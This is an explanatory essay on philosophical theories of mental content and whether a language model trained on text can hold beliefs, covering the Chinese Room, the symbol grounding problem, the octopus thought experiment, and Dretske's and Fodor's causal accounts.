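# Theories of mental content and whether an AI trained only on text can hold beliefs

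## What a belief is, and what a language model is given to learn from

A belief, in the sense philosophers use, is the attitude a person has toward anything they take to be the case. A person can believe something without strong conviction and without thinking about it. Someone who learned at school that Canberra is the capital of Australia still believes it while asleep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives equally mundane examples, such as believing that we have heads or that a coffee mug is on the desk. Beliefs are puzzling because they are about something beyond themselves. A belief about Canberra is about a city, perhaps one on the other side of the planet, and is true or false depending on the facts in Australia. Philosophers call this feature intentionality, a technical word with no special link to intending. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*,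 describe it as aboutness, which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks.

A theory of content is an account of what makes a state, such as a thought, about one thing rather than another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with the question of why a thought about horses is not a thought about sheep. Large language models, computer systems that learn from huge quantities of text to produce more of it, are a new test case. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model will answer "Canberra". The makers of these systems already use the language of belief to describe them. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reports testing whether Claude "will say something it believes is false" under pressure from a user. Whether the word "believes" is literally true of a system that has encountered Canberra only in text depends on what gives a state its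 content, and philosophers do not agree on what does.

### Content, reference and error

A teacher might say "Canberra is the capital of Australia" to a class, a publisher might print it in an atlas, and a language model might produce it in reply to a question.

The content of a sentence or a mental state is what it represents, which determines when it is true. The belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia, for example, is true if that city is the capital of that country, and false otherwise. Reference is the narrower relation between a word or concept and the thing it picks out, as "Canberra" picks out the city. Beliefs about the same thing can differ in content. "Cicero" and "Tully" name the same Roman, yet, as Dennett and Haugeland point out, Tom may believe that Cicero denounced Catiline without believing that Tully did.

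A person can have beliefs about something they have never encountered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of Ava, who believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist although she has never seen him in person. Similarly, many people have beliefs about Canberra only from reading and hearsay. So never having been to Canberra doesn't by itself tell us much about whether a language model can have beliefs about it. But unlike Ava, who has met other people, a model that learned from text alone has met nobody.

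Beliefs can also be wrong. A person who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia has a belief about Australia's capital that misrepresents it. Any theory of content has to allow for such errors, which is difficult. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the standard example of a frog with a neural state that is triggered by flies and occasionally by bees. If the state were about whatever triggers it, its content would be "fly or bee", and the frog would never be mistaken. A theory therefore needs a standard by which the state is wrong when a bee triggers it. The same requirement applies to a language model that answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital. The answer is false whether or not anything inside the model has content. But if nothing does, the answer is false only in the way a misprint in an atlas is, and the model itself is not mistaken.

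The atlas also raises the distinction between derived and original content. Dennett and Haugeland ask what makes the ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" about Napoleon. The usual answer is that people who know or believe things about Napoleon use those marks to communicate. The marks therefore have derived content, which they get from their users. The teacher's belief about Canberra seems to have original content, because it would be about Canberra even if nobody ever interpreted it.

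Dennett and Haugeland consider the view that a machine's content, like that of ink on a page, is always borrowed from people. They describe an encyclopedia loaded into a computer, with its index rebuilt as a question-answering system. Naive users might think they were talking to someone, but the system would still be a tool, with goals and aboutness that came from us. They add that this line of thought is persuasive but not really an argument, and the approach they find most promising denies that mental representations have any special original content. A drinks machine illustrates the issue. It is built to accept American quarters and enters a certain physical state when one drops in. If a worthless slug triggers that state, that counts as an error. In Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight and dimensions, the same state would "mean" a Panamanian coin, and the American quarter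 would be the slug. Only people's use of the machine would have changed. Believers in original content accept this for vending machines but deny it for minds, while Dennett sees no such boundary. If he is right, having "merely derived" content does not set a language model apart from us, because our own content is not of a higher grade.

The encyclopedia is also an imperfect stand-in for a language model, because people write an encyclopedia's index and know what each entry is for, whereas nobody writes a model's internal states.

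Any theory of mental content must explain how we can think about things that don't exist. Franz Brentano, who brought intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874, noticed that thinking of something looks like a relation but doesn't follow the rules for relations. Cleopatra cannot kiss Caesar unless both of them exist, but when someone thinks of something, Brentano wrote in an appendix of 1911, "the object of his thinking need not exist at all". People have believed in Poseidon and children believe in Santa Claus, and these are different beliefs though neither Poseidon nor Santa Claus exists. Dennett and Haugeland deny that such beliefs are about ideas in the believer's head, because an atheist can agree that the idea of Poseidon exists without believing in Poseidon. Brentano's own phrase, "intentional inexistence", is a poor guide to the puzzle, and Crane warns in *Brentano's concept of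 intentional inexistence* that analytic philosophers have often misread it. The puzzle blocks the quickest argument against beliefs in a language model, which is that every contentful thought requires contact with its object. If that were true, nobody could think about Poseidon. A defender of contact can reply that we build the idea of Poseidon out of other ideas, such as sea and beard, that did begin in contact. That reply may be right, but it is already a substantive theory of content.

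### Three questions that come apart

Discussions of whether language models "understand" tend to conflate three questions, about words, internal states and belief. Millière and Buckner rightly treat them in separate sections of their survey.

The question about words is whether the string "Canberra is the capital of Australia" means anything when a model produces it. Even if it does, that doesn't show that the model has internal states about Canberra. The same sentence is meaningful when printed in an atlas, and no one supposes that the paper has such states.

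The question about internal states is whether anything in the model's own processing has content, and in particular whether anything there is about Canberra. Here too, having content would not be enough for belief. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that align with the Earth's field. In the northern hemisphere, this steers them down, away from oxygen-rich water that is toxic to them. The philosopher Fred Dretske was willing to say that the magnet system represents the direction of safe water, but he did not credit the bacterium with beliefs, because it has no integrated set of such systems and no associative learning.

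A belief requires more than content, since people can take different attitudes to the same content, as when one person hopes for what another doubts. Philosophers usually sort attitudes by direction of fit, as in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*. A belief ought to match the world, while the world would have to change to match a desire. Suppose a teacher asks a model for a quiz with plausible wrong options, and it writes "Sydney is the capital of Australia". Some internal state may well carry that content, but the model need not hold it true. Philosophers who think of beliefs as stored representations say that the representation has to play a belief-like role by being available for inference and planning.

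Philosophers disagree about whether belief depends on inner states that have content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. We know nothing about what goes on in his head, yet it still seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points. Philosophers who find this convincing hold that belief consists in a pattern of actual and potential behaviour. They could accept that a language model has beliefs without first settling whether any of its particular inner states has content.

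### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which at the start is the same wherever that token occurs. Layer by layer it then revises the vectors in light of the surrounding text, through a mechanism called attention that mixes in information from other tokens according to their relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this is how the vector for "it" comes to carry information from "class". At the end the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one:

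P(token*ᵢ* | token₁, token₂, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁)

Given "The capital of Australia is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Canberra" (or its first token). To write longer text, it picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation.

Training sets the network's weights, which start out useless. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the network predicts the next token in existing text, often trillions of words of it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token. If it gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6; at 0.9, it is about 0.1. The network gets only the text and the size of its errors, with no separate information that Canberra is a city or that cities are places. If an author wrote "Sydney" by mistake,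 the algorithm makes "Sydney" more probable in that spot.

Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text and bad at following instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on example prompts with good responses, and then on responses that people have ranked for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Many recent models also learn at this stage to write out intermediate steps before answering. Post-training adds people's judgments of the model's answers, which pretraining lacks. A rater who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia will mark down "Sydney" however many web pages contain the error.

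A model's training objective doesn't fully describe what the trained model does, so one has to examine the model itself to find out whether it represents the world. People sometimes argue that since a model's training consists in predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all it does, and it therefore can't reason or represent anything. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The argument also leaves out post-training.

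### Looking inside with probes and interventions

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Researchers can read all of them, but it is hard to know what they represent. For example, researchers might hypothesize that a model tracks whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, which would explain why it continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

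A probe tests whether a model's activations carry a piece of information, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Researchers record the activations at some layer for many sentences where they know the answer, train a simple classifier to predict the answer from those activations alone, and test it on new sentences. High accuracy means that the activations carry the information, but not that the model uses it.

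An intervention tests whether the model uses the information a probe detects. Researchers change the activations, for instance by erasing that information while leaving the rest alone, and check whether the model makes the verb errors the hypothesis predicts. Millière and Buckner report that Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022, and that erasing the information about grammatical number damaged the model's verb agreement.

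Researchers can use the two methods together to study a mistake. Suppose a model gives a singular subject a plural verb, and the probe classifies its activations as "plural". If pushing the activations toward "singular" corrects the verb, that is some evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject. The evidence is limited because "misrepresented" presupposes that the state had the function of tracking number, which no probe can establish. The standard of correctness has to come from a theory of content. The Canberra example is also harder than verb agreement, because grammatical number is a feature of the text in front of the model, while the location of Australia's government is a fact about the world outside that text.

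### What "no experience of the world" covers

A purely text-only model is trained without images, sound or sensors, and takes no actions during training. One well-known objection is that this leaves it like someone trying to learn a first language from a dictionary. The model still has an indirect causal connection to a place like Canberra, because people who lived in the city, mapped it and reported from it wrote much of the text about it, and that text shaped the model's weights. Much of the argument over text-only models concerns whether such a connection is enough for the model to have beliefs about the city.

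The leading systems of 2026 are no longer trained only on text. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company trained its flagship model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI's developer documentation for *GPT-6 Astra* lists text and images as inputs and text as the only output, and recommends the model for operating computers. Anthropic says its Claude 5.5 models also take in text and images, produce text, and can work as agents that run code and use websites and apps. Such systems can act, though only on computers, and receive the results.

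GPT-6 Astra is closer to the pure case than the list of media suggests, though. Part of the audio and video reached it as transcripts, captions or metadata, which are also text. The photographs, too, are records that other people made and selected. The pure case is still the right place to start because it isolates what text can do. If text is enough for content about Canberra, a system that also has images presumably has that content too. Otherwise, someone has to explain what a photograph of Canberra adds that a description could not, and that explanation will also be a theory of content. Millière and Buckner describe an argument from Mollo and Millière that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world.

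Five accounts of content offer different ways to decide whether a language model can have beliefs about Canberra. On a causal account, a state is about whatever reliably causes it, so the question is whether Canberra counts as a cause of the model's states when it affects them only through what people have written. In teleosemantics, a state's content depends on what evolution, learning or design selected it to do, so the answer depends on the details of training. Externalists about reference, following Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, hold that a speaker can refer to Canberra by picking up the name from a community whose use of it traces back to the city. Conceptual role theorists hold that the content of "Canberra" comes from its connections to other concepts, such as "capital" and "Australia", and text contains many traces of those connections. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs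 if attributing them is the best way to explain and predict what it does.

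## The view that symbols without experience have no content

All five accounts leave a text-only model at least some chance of having beliefs about Canberra. An older view holds that it can have none, because a system that has only ever handled symbols has nothing to tie them to what they are about, so "Canberra" is just a shape to it. Four thought experiments made this view famous: a man in a locked room, a machine that chats about apples, a Chinese dictionary and an octopus. Their authors disagree about what is missing, and so about what would supply it, though people often cite the four as if they made the same point.

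### Searle's Chinese Room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although the story doesn't include this detail. Schank's programs could give the same kind of answer because they stored general information about restaurants. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understands the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that running the right program is never enough by itself for understanding.

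Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. He receives three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching shapes to shapes and handing certain shapes back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and what he hands back the answers. In time his answers look just like a native speaker's. He also gets stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. To someone outside, the two sets of answers are equally good. But he knows the English story is about a hamburger and has no idea what the Chinese one is about.

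The argument runs as follows:

1. A computer running a program manipulates symbols by their shapes alone.
2. A person could carry out the same manipulations on Chinese symbols without understanding any Chinese.
3. So carrying out the manipulations is not enough for understanding.
4. So nothing understands Chinese solely because it runs a certain program.

Searle draws the same conclusion about intentionality in general, and therefore about belief. He writes that formal symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics".

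The word "solely" limits Searle's claim. He accepts that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines, and he allows that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain would think too. He compares asking which materials could do this to asking whether photosynthesis needs chlorophyll. He argues that running a program does not by itself produce thought, just as simulating a rainstorm on a computer does not make anyone wet. Someone who thinks that a model's states get their content from its causal history as well as its program can therefore accept the whole argument.

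Critics at Berkeley gave what Searle calls the systems reply, which says that the man is only part of a larger system, including the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. If the critics say that he now contains two subsystems, one for each language, Searle replies that the two are not remotely alike. The English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He adds that the critics' sole reason for believing that a subsystem understands Chinese is the quality of its answers, and that the dispute is over whether good answers are sufficient for understanding. By the critics' standard, he thinks, his stomach would understand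 things too, since it also takes in inputs and transforms them.

The memorising move wrongly assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no part of that person can represent it. People see depth partly because their visual systems register tiny differences between the images in the two eyes, yet most people don't know about those differences. The man's ignorance therefore doesn't settle what the memorised system represents. Our intuitions about such a system are also weak evidence, given its scale. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had more than 10¹¹ weights (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*). Each weight takes part in roughly two arithmetic operations per token, so a man doing one operation a second would need some 6,000 years to produce a single token. Still, Searle is right that good answers don't by themselves show that the system understands.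 The systems reply leaves open the possibility that it does, and deciding the question requires a theory of content.

In the robot reply, Searle's critics at Yale proposed putting the program inside a robot that has a camera for eyes and can walk and hammer nails. Searle points out that they concede that manipulating symbols isn't enough, because they add causal relations with the world. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. He doesn't see what the camera records or intend to move the robot's arm. In his view, the robot has no intentional states.

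The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects the robot reply with causal theories of reference, on which a symbol's content doesn't depend on what the man in the room knows. If hamburgers reliably cause a certain symbol to arrive from the camera, the symbol may be about hamburgers even if he can't tell, just as a child can see a hamburger without knowing how light reaches the retina. Searle's answer therefore works only if content has to be available to whoever manipulates the symbols, which causal theorists deny. Understanding a language is also different from having beliefs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* observes, a sophisticated robot might have a dog's beliefs and desires without understanding any human language.

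Searle also holds that any theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats is false. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, had written in 1979 that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. For Searle, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. Real beliefs, he says, can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. He admits that he is asserting this without argument, but few people would want a theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats. Theories that tie belief closely to behaviour have the most difficulty avoiding that result.

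### Putnam's machine without sense organs

Hilary Putnam asked a similar question about reference. In "Brains in a Vat", the first chapter of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he begins with an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and hasn't drawn him, so looking like something isn't enough to refer to it. Putnam then describes a machine that converses as well as a person but has no eyes, ears or limbs. It can talk about apples but couldn't recognise one. People have what Putnam calls language entry rules, which lead from seeing an apple to saying "I see an apple", and language exit rules, which lead from saying "I'm going to buy some apples" to buying them. The machine's rules only lead from sentences to other sentences.

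1. A speaker's words refer to things only if perception and action tie the speaker's use of language to those things.
2. The machine has no perception and takes no action beyond producing sentences.
3. So the machine's word "apple" does not refer to apples.

Putnam anticipated the objection that the machine does have a connection to apples through its programmers, who have seen some. He thought this link too weak to matter, because the machine would go on producing sentences about apples even if every apple disappeared.

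A language model is more closely linked to the world than a machine with hand-written rules. If Australia's parliament had never left Melbourne, where it sat until 1927, people would have written different sentences, and a model trained on them would name Melbourne as the capital. But a finished model with no access to news still fails Putnam's test in one respect, because it would go on describing Canberra if the city vanished tomorrow.

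That test is too demanding if every word has to pass it. Astronomers could keep referring to a distant star for centuries after it had burned out, because its last light would still be on the way. Putnam's defender can reply that the astronomers' language as a whole connects to perception and action at many points, even if some of their words don't, whereas a text-only model's language connects at none. This version of the requirement is more plausible, and the psychologist Stevan Harnad built a theory around something like it.

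### Harnad's dictionary and his remedy

If you had to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone, each string of unfamiliar marks you looked up would lead only to more unfamiliar marks. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad considers this difficult but possible if you already speak another language. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts in something like this way, but they could draw on a first language and on their experience of the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible to learn a first language from such a dictionary alone, and he says a program that has only symbols to work with is in the same position.

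1. In a purely symbolic system, the only thing that could give a symbol meaning is its connection to other symbols.
2. Connections among symbols that have no meaning of their own cannot produce any.
3. So no symbol in the system has meaning of its own, and whatever meaning the symbols seem to have comes from the people who interpret them.

A conceptual role theorist would reject the second premise. In Harnad's account, meaning has to enter the network of symbols from outside before it can spread among them. But if a word's meaning consists partly in its relations to other words, those relations don't have to pass along existing meaning.

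Harnad's remedy is to ground a small set of symbols in the senses. A person who looks at horses forms what he calls iconic representations, which are internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina. These are enough to judge how alike two horses look. To identify something as a horse, the person also needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from anything one might confuse with them. The word "horse" names whatever this representation picks out. If "stripes" is grounded in the same way, "zebra" can be described as "horse" plus "stripes", and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one from the description.

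Harnad thinks that once a basic set of words is grounded, the rest of the language can inherit meaning from it through description. This is how most people can learn about Canberra by reading. On his account, a text-only model can't do the same because none of the words it read has a sensory basis.

Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he did not count neural networks among them. He suggested using networks to learn the sensory features that ground the basic words. A text-only language model is the kind of mechanism he hoped would do this, but its input consists entirely of the symbols he thought needed grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a similar problem arises for such models, even though their vectors are not arbitrary in the way that symbols are. Words that occur in similar contexts get nearby vectors, but those contexts are also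 text, so it is still unclear what connects the vectors to anything other than text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings of "grounding". The two most relevant here are sensorimotor grounding, a link to perception and movement, and referential grounding, a link between an internal state and the thing in the world it is about. They think the grounding problem is about reference. On that reading, Harnad offers the senses as a way to secure reference, which leaves open whether they are the only way.

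The sceptics also disagree about whether visual input would give a system's symbols meaning. Under Harnad's test, symbols mean something if the system can discriminate, identify and describe the things they refer to. Systems such as GPT-6 Astra, which learned from images as well as text, may pass that test for many visible things. Searle, however, would regard the images as just more symbols.

### The octopus and the bear

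The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this line of thought to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), whose title refers to natural language understanding. By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation M between the set E of expressions and the set I of communicative intents:

M ⊆ E × I

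Each member of M pairs an expression with an intent that a speaker might use it to communicate. For example, a person who says "It's cold in here" may want someone to close the window. Understanding the sentence means recovering that intent, which concerns a window and not language. Bender and Koller also recognise conventional meaning, the part of a sentence's meaning that stays the same across uses, and they hold that it too links language to something outside it.

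Bender and Koller use a thought experiment about an octopus to illustrate the problem of learning from form alone. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It can't see the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. Its small talk is convincing. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can reply with vague praise and go undetected, because she will read a meaning into whatever it sends. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus now fails, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

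1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which concern things outside language.
2. A system trained only to predict text receives expressions and no intents.
3. A learner can't work out a relation between two things from examples of only one of them.
4. So a system trained only to predict text can't learn meaning.

As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues summarise this argument in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a system trained on form alone cannot learn meaning, however large it becomes. In 2021, Bender and other colleagues gave the idea its best-known slogan when they called language models "stochastic parrots".

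The third premise is too strong. A shop's record of its umbrella sales contains no weather data, but sales rise when it rains, so a system that learned to predict the record well might develop an internal state that tracks rain. Similarly, people's intentions affect what they write, so text carries evidence of those intentions. The sales record doesn't establish that the hidden cause is rain rather than something else with the same pattern. Whether structure alone could single out the right subject matter is a serious problem, particularly for conceptual role theories, but it is a different problem from having no evidence about the other side of the relation.

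The argument also applies only to systems whose whole training consists in predicting text. Raters' judgments in post-training carry some information about intent.

### When behaviour no longer separates the cases

Bender and Koller tried the bear question and some simple arithmetic on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it gave no correct or useful answers to either, as Neon Vagabond's *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts. Today's leading chat systems can advise someone who has two sticks and faces an angry bear to make noise and look large rather than run, and can explain how to turn a stick into a crude spear. They can also suggest improvements to a coconut catapult. Training on images can't fully explain this, because the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in late 2022 took in only text and could already give such advice.

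A sceptic can reply that the models have read far more than the octopus, including wildlife leaflets and survival manuals, while the octopus had only the messages of two islanders. That is true, but it also makes the original example less persuasive. A person who had never heard of bears would have trouble helping the islander too, so the octopus may fail because it has read too little rather than because it has learned only from text.

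Models still make some mistakes that people don't. Van Duijn and colleagues report an experiment by McCoy and others in which GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the hidden sentence was likely text, but only 13 per cent when it was unlikely. Later models that reason step by step do much better, though the probability of the answer still affects them. Such results suggest that a model's grasp of a task can be shallow, but they are poor evidence for the octopus argument. Decoding a cipher involves only form, so a learner that has seen only form should be at no disadvantage.

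Neon Vagabond describes the octopus scenarios as "illustrative, not diagnostic". If that is right, good advice about bears doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because the scenarios were only meant to illustrate a general principle. But if no behaviour could count against the principle, the octopus's failure can't support it either, and the principle needs another defence.

Searle's and Putnam's arguments are weakened less, since both assumed perfect conversation from the start. The sceptical case now rests on the claim they share, that a system could say everything a person says and still have no thoughts about any of it. That is possible on several theories of content, but it doesn't follow that language models are such systems. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey, taken before ChatGPT appeared, in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only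 on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

The case is different again for a model that can act. When an AI agent deletes a file and then can't open it, it gets feedback from the world on its use of "file" and "delete". In Putnam's terms, the agent has a language exit rule, if only for things inside a computer. Van Duijn and colleagues think this weakens the octopus argument, but they note that the feedback mostly arrives as text and changes the model's weights only if developers use it for further training. They know of no study that tests whether acting in this way changes how a model represents the world.

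### What counts as a connection

The sceptical arguments depend on the idea that a learner with only form has no connection to what the form is about. A text-only model receives only text by definition, but it doesn't follow that nothing connects its states to the world beyond the text. A seismograph's trace is only ink on paper, but earthquakes shape it. Text by people who knew Canberra gives the model a connection of this sort to the city, and the disagreement is about whether it is the right kind of connection to give the model's states content.

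A causal theorist can accept that a model's state is connected to Canberra through other people's writing, but then has to explain why the state would be about the city and not the word "Canberra", which is much closer in the causal chain. Teleosemanticists count the connection if the state was useful in training partly because it tracked facts about the city.

Externalists about reference require even less of the individual learner, who can borrow the name from other people. It is less clear whether a model can do this, particularly if borrowing requires intending to use the name as others do.

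Conceptual role theorists doubt that every concept needs a connection to its object. Their standard examples are "justice", "prime number" and "quark", since no one learns what these words mean by perceiving instances. Colour words seem to be a harder case, but evidence from colour vocabulary and from people born blind suggests that language conveys more visual information than one might expect.

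Interpretationists care about the connection only insofar as it helps explain and predict what the system does. For them, whether the model can tell the islander what to do about the bear is a relevant test, although one good answer would not establish that the model has a belief about bears.

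## The view that a state is about what reliably causes it

On a causal theory of mental content, what something represents depends on what caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* introduces this idea with a photograph of one of two identical twins. The photograph looks equally like both twins, but it is of Judy and not Trudy because Judy was in front of the camera. Similarly, thoughts about dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. The cause can be distant, and the thinker needn't know how the connection works. An indirect link from Canberra to a language model might therefore be enough for the model's states to be about Canberra, and Millière and Buckner think the training text arguably establishes that link.

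The difficulty is that any state has many causes, and most of them are not what it is about. A blow to the head might make someone think of a dog, but the thought would not be about the blow. Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor proposed the best-known ways of picking out the causes that determine what a state is about.

### Dretske on information

Dretske started from information, which he thought was in the world before there were any minds. Tracks in the snow carry information about the animals in a wood even if nobody ever reads them. In his book of 1981, he proposed that a signal r carries the information that some thing s has the property F if and only if

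P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives the example of a fuel gauge. The gauge carries the information that there is petrol left only if its reading, together with what the receiver already knows, makes this certain. The connection also has to be lawful. A thermometer carries information about the temperature of its own room but not the room next door, even if both happen to be at 22 degrees.

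Dretske had three reasons for requiring certainty. If a probability of 90 per cent were enough, a signal could carry the information that something is red and the information that it is round without carrying the information that it is both, because the probability of both could be below 90 per cent. Information could also be lost in copying. If C makes B 91 per cent likely and B makes A 91 per cent likely, C may make A less than 90 per cent likely, although each step meets the threshold. Finally, he thought that information should be enough for knowledge, and someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red, even though the probability is 94 per cent.

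Suppes, in *Probability and information*, replied that requiring a probability of 1 was a mistake, but not one fatal to the project. Dretske had expected the objection that nothing is ever certain. He answered that we calculate these probabilities while holding background conditions fixed, such as that the gauge's spring hasn't broken.

A more serious problem is that Dretske's information can't be false. A signal carries the information that s is F only if the probability that s is F, given the signal, is 1, and in that case s is F. No signal could carry the information that Sydney is the capital of Australia, yet many people believe it. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the more general point that causal and informational relations don't by themselves explain how a state can be incorrect.

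Dretske's solution was that learning determines a state's content. A child learning what birds are sees various birds and other animals, and someone corrects the child's mistakes. Eventually something in the child's head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has triggered a state that developed to carry information about birds, so the child has a false belief.

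Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which learning stops. He added that if the aeroplane had flown over during the lessons, it would have triggered the same state, so we could equally say that the child learned the concept "bird or aeroplane" and has now applied it correctly. If we reply that the teacher meant to teach "bird", we are relying on the content of the teacher's thoughts, and the theory was supposed to explain where such content comes from.

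Fodor's first objection hardly affects a language model, because its weights stop changing when its developers stop training it. The second affects the model more than it affects the child, because nobody corrects the text during pretraining, and the model is trained on the mistakes along with everything else.

Dretske's definition is also hard for a model to meet. Some of what people write is false, so reading a claim rarely makes it certain that the claim is true, and under his definition a state that depends on such text carries no information about the matter. But the same would be true of a person who relies on newspapers. Dretske discusses maps, where information reaches the user only if the map-maker is faithful, and he could similarly treat the reliability of writers as one of the conditions we hold fixed. That is plausible for the capital of Australia, on which nearly all texts agree,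 but much less so for home remedies.

### A horse on a dark night

Suppose Anna sees a horse on a dark night and takes it for a cow. Let COW be the mental state that normally goes with thinking of cows. If a state is about whatever reliably causes it, then COW must mean "cow or horse on a dark night", because horses on dark nights reliably cause it too. But Anna is looking at a horse on a dark night, so on this view she hasn't made a mistake.

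We could make any error count as correct in the same way, by adding its cause to the content. Fodor called this the disjunction problem in 1984, and the frog that responds to both flies and bees is an example of it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation in machine learning has to face it.

One fix is to count only what causes COW under normal conditions, such as daylight. Fodor asked why COW should keep that meaning after dark. We could just as well say that it means "cow" by day and "cow or horse" by night. The theory needs a non-semantic reason why the daytime causes fix COW's meaning at all hours.

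The disjunction problem also arises in cases that involve no error. If someone asks Anna which animal gives us milk, the question causes COW, and she has made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* therefore warn against treating the disjunction problem and the problem of error as one. Causes like this are particularly important for a text-only model because its state responds only to talk about cows, while Anna's also responds to cows.

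### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, which he developed in 1987 and 1990, was that some causal connections exist only because another one does. COW means "cow" if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that cows cause COW.
2. If anything else causes COW, it does so only because cows do, and cows don't cause COW because it does.
3. This dependence holds at the present moment, and is not just a matter of how the connections arose.

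To test the second condition, we imagine breaking one connection and see whether the other survives. If cows stopped causing COW in Anna, horses on dark nights would stop too, because they only caused it by passing for cows. But if she got better at recognising horses in the dark, cows would still cause COW. The connection between horses and COW therefore depends on the one between cows and COW, and not the reverse, so Anna is wrong when a horse causes COW. The connection between questions about milk and COW is dependent in the same way, since those questions bring COW to mind only because cows can.

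The third condition deals with cases such as Pavlov's dogs. They salivated at a bell only because they had earlier salivated at food, but nobody would say that their salivation means "food".

Fodor's laws connect kinds and properties rather than individuals. This helps with unicorns, since there could be a law about what unicorns would cause even though there aren't any. But it means the theory doesn't apply directly to a name like "Canberra", which needs a further account, such as one based on the history of the name's use. The theory is better suited to concepts such as "cow" or "capital city".

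Philosophers have raised several objections, including that an electrode in the right place could cause COW whether or not cows do, so the second condition would almost never hold. This is mostly hypothetical for people, but researchers routinely set the activations of language models by hand. If the objection works, though, it also counts against Fodor's theory for brains, so it gives no special reason to deny that models' states have content.

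Another objection concerns things that the thinker can't tell apart. People once took jadeite and nephrite for a single mineral, jade. Breaking the connection between either mineral and the thought of jade would also break the other mineral's connection, so neither connection depends asymmetrically on the other. Frances Egan, commenting on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, raises a related worry about causal and teleological theories. The natural relations they rely on connect a mental state to undetached cow parts as well as to cows.

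Critics also ask why horses should cause COW only because cows do. It would be circular to answer that Anna mistakes horses for cows, because that assumes COW already means "cow", which the dependence was supposed to explain. A non-circular answer is that horses look like cows in the dark, but then the cow-like look causes COW, and it is no longer clear why COW isn't about the look.

### From a railway station to an activation

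The same doubt arises for a language model, where the text stands between the world and the model's state. Suppose the compiler of a gazetteer learns that a town has a railway station and records it, the entry becomes part of a model's training text, and training adjusts the weights. When a user later asks about the town, the model's activations enter a state that we can label "station" or "no station". The user's question triggers the state, while the town had its effect earlier, through the weights. Human memory works similarly when someone reads a gazetteer in June and answers a question in December.

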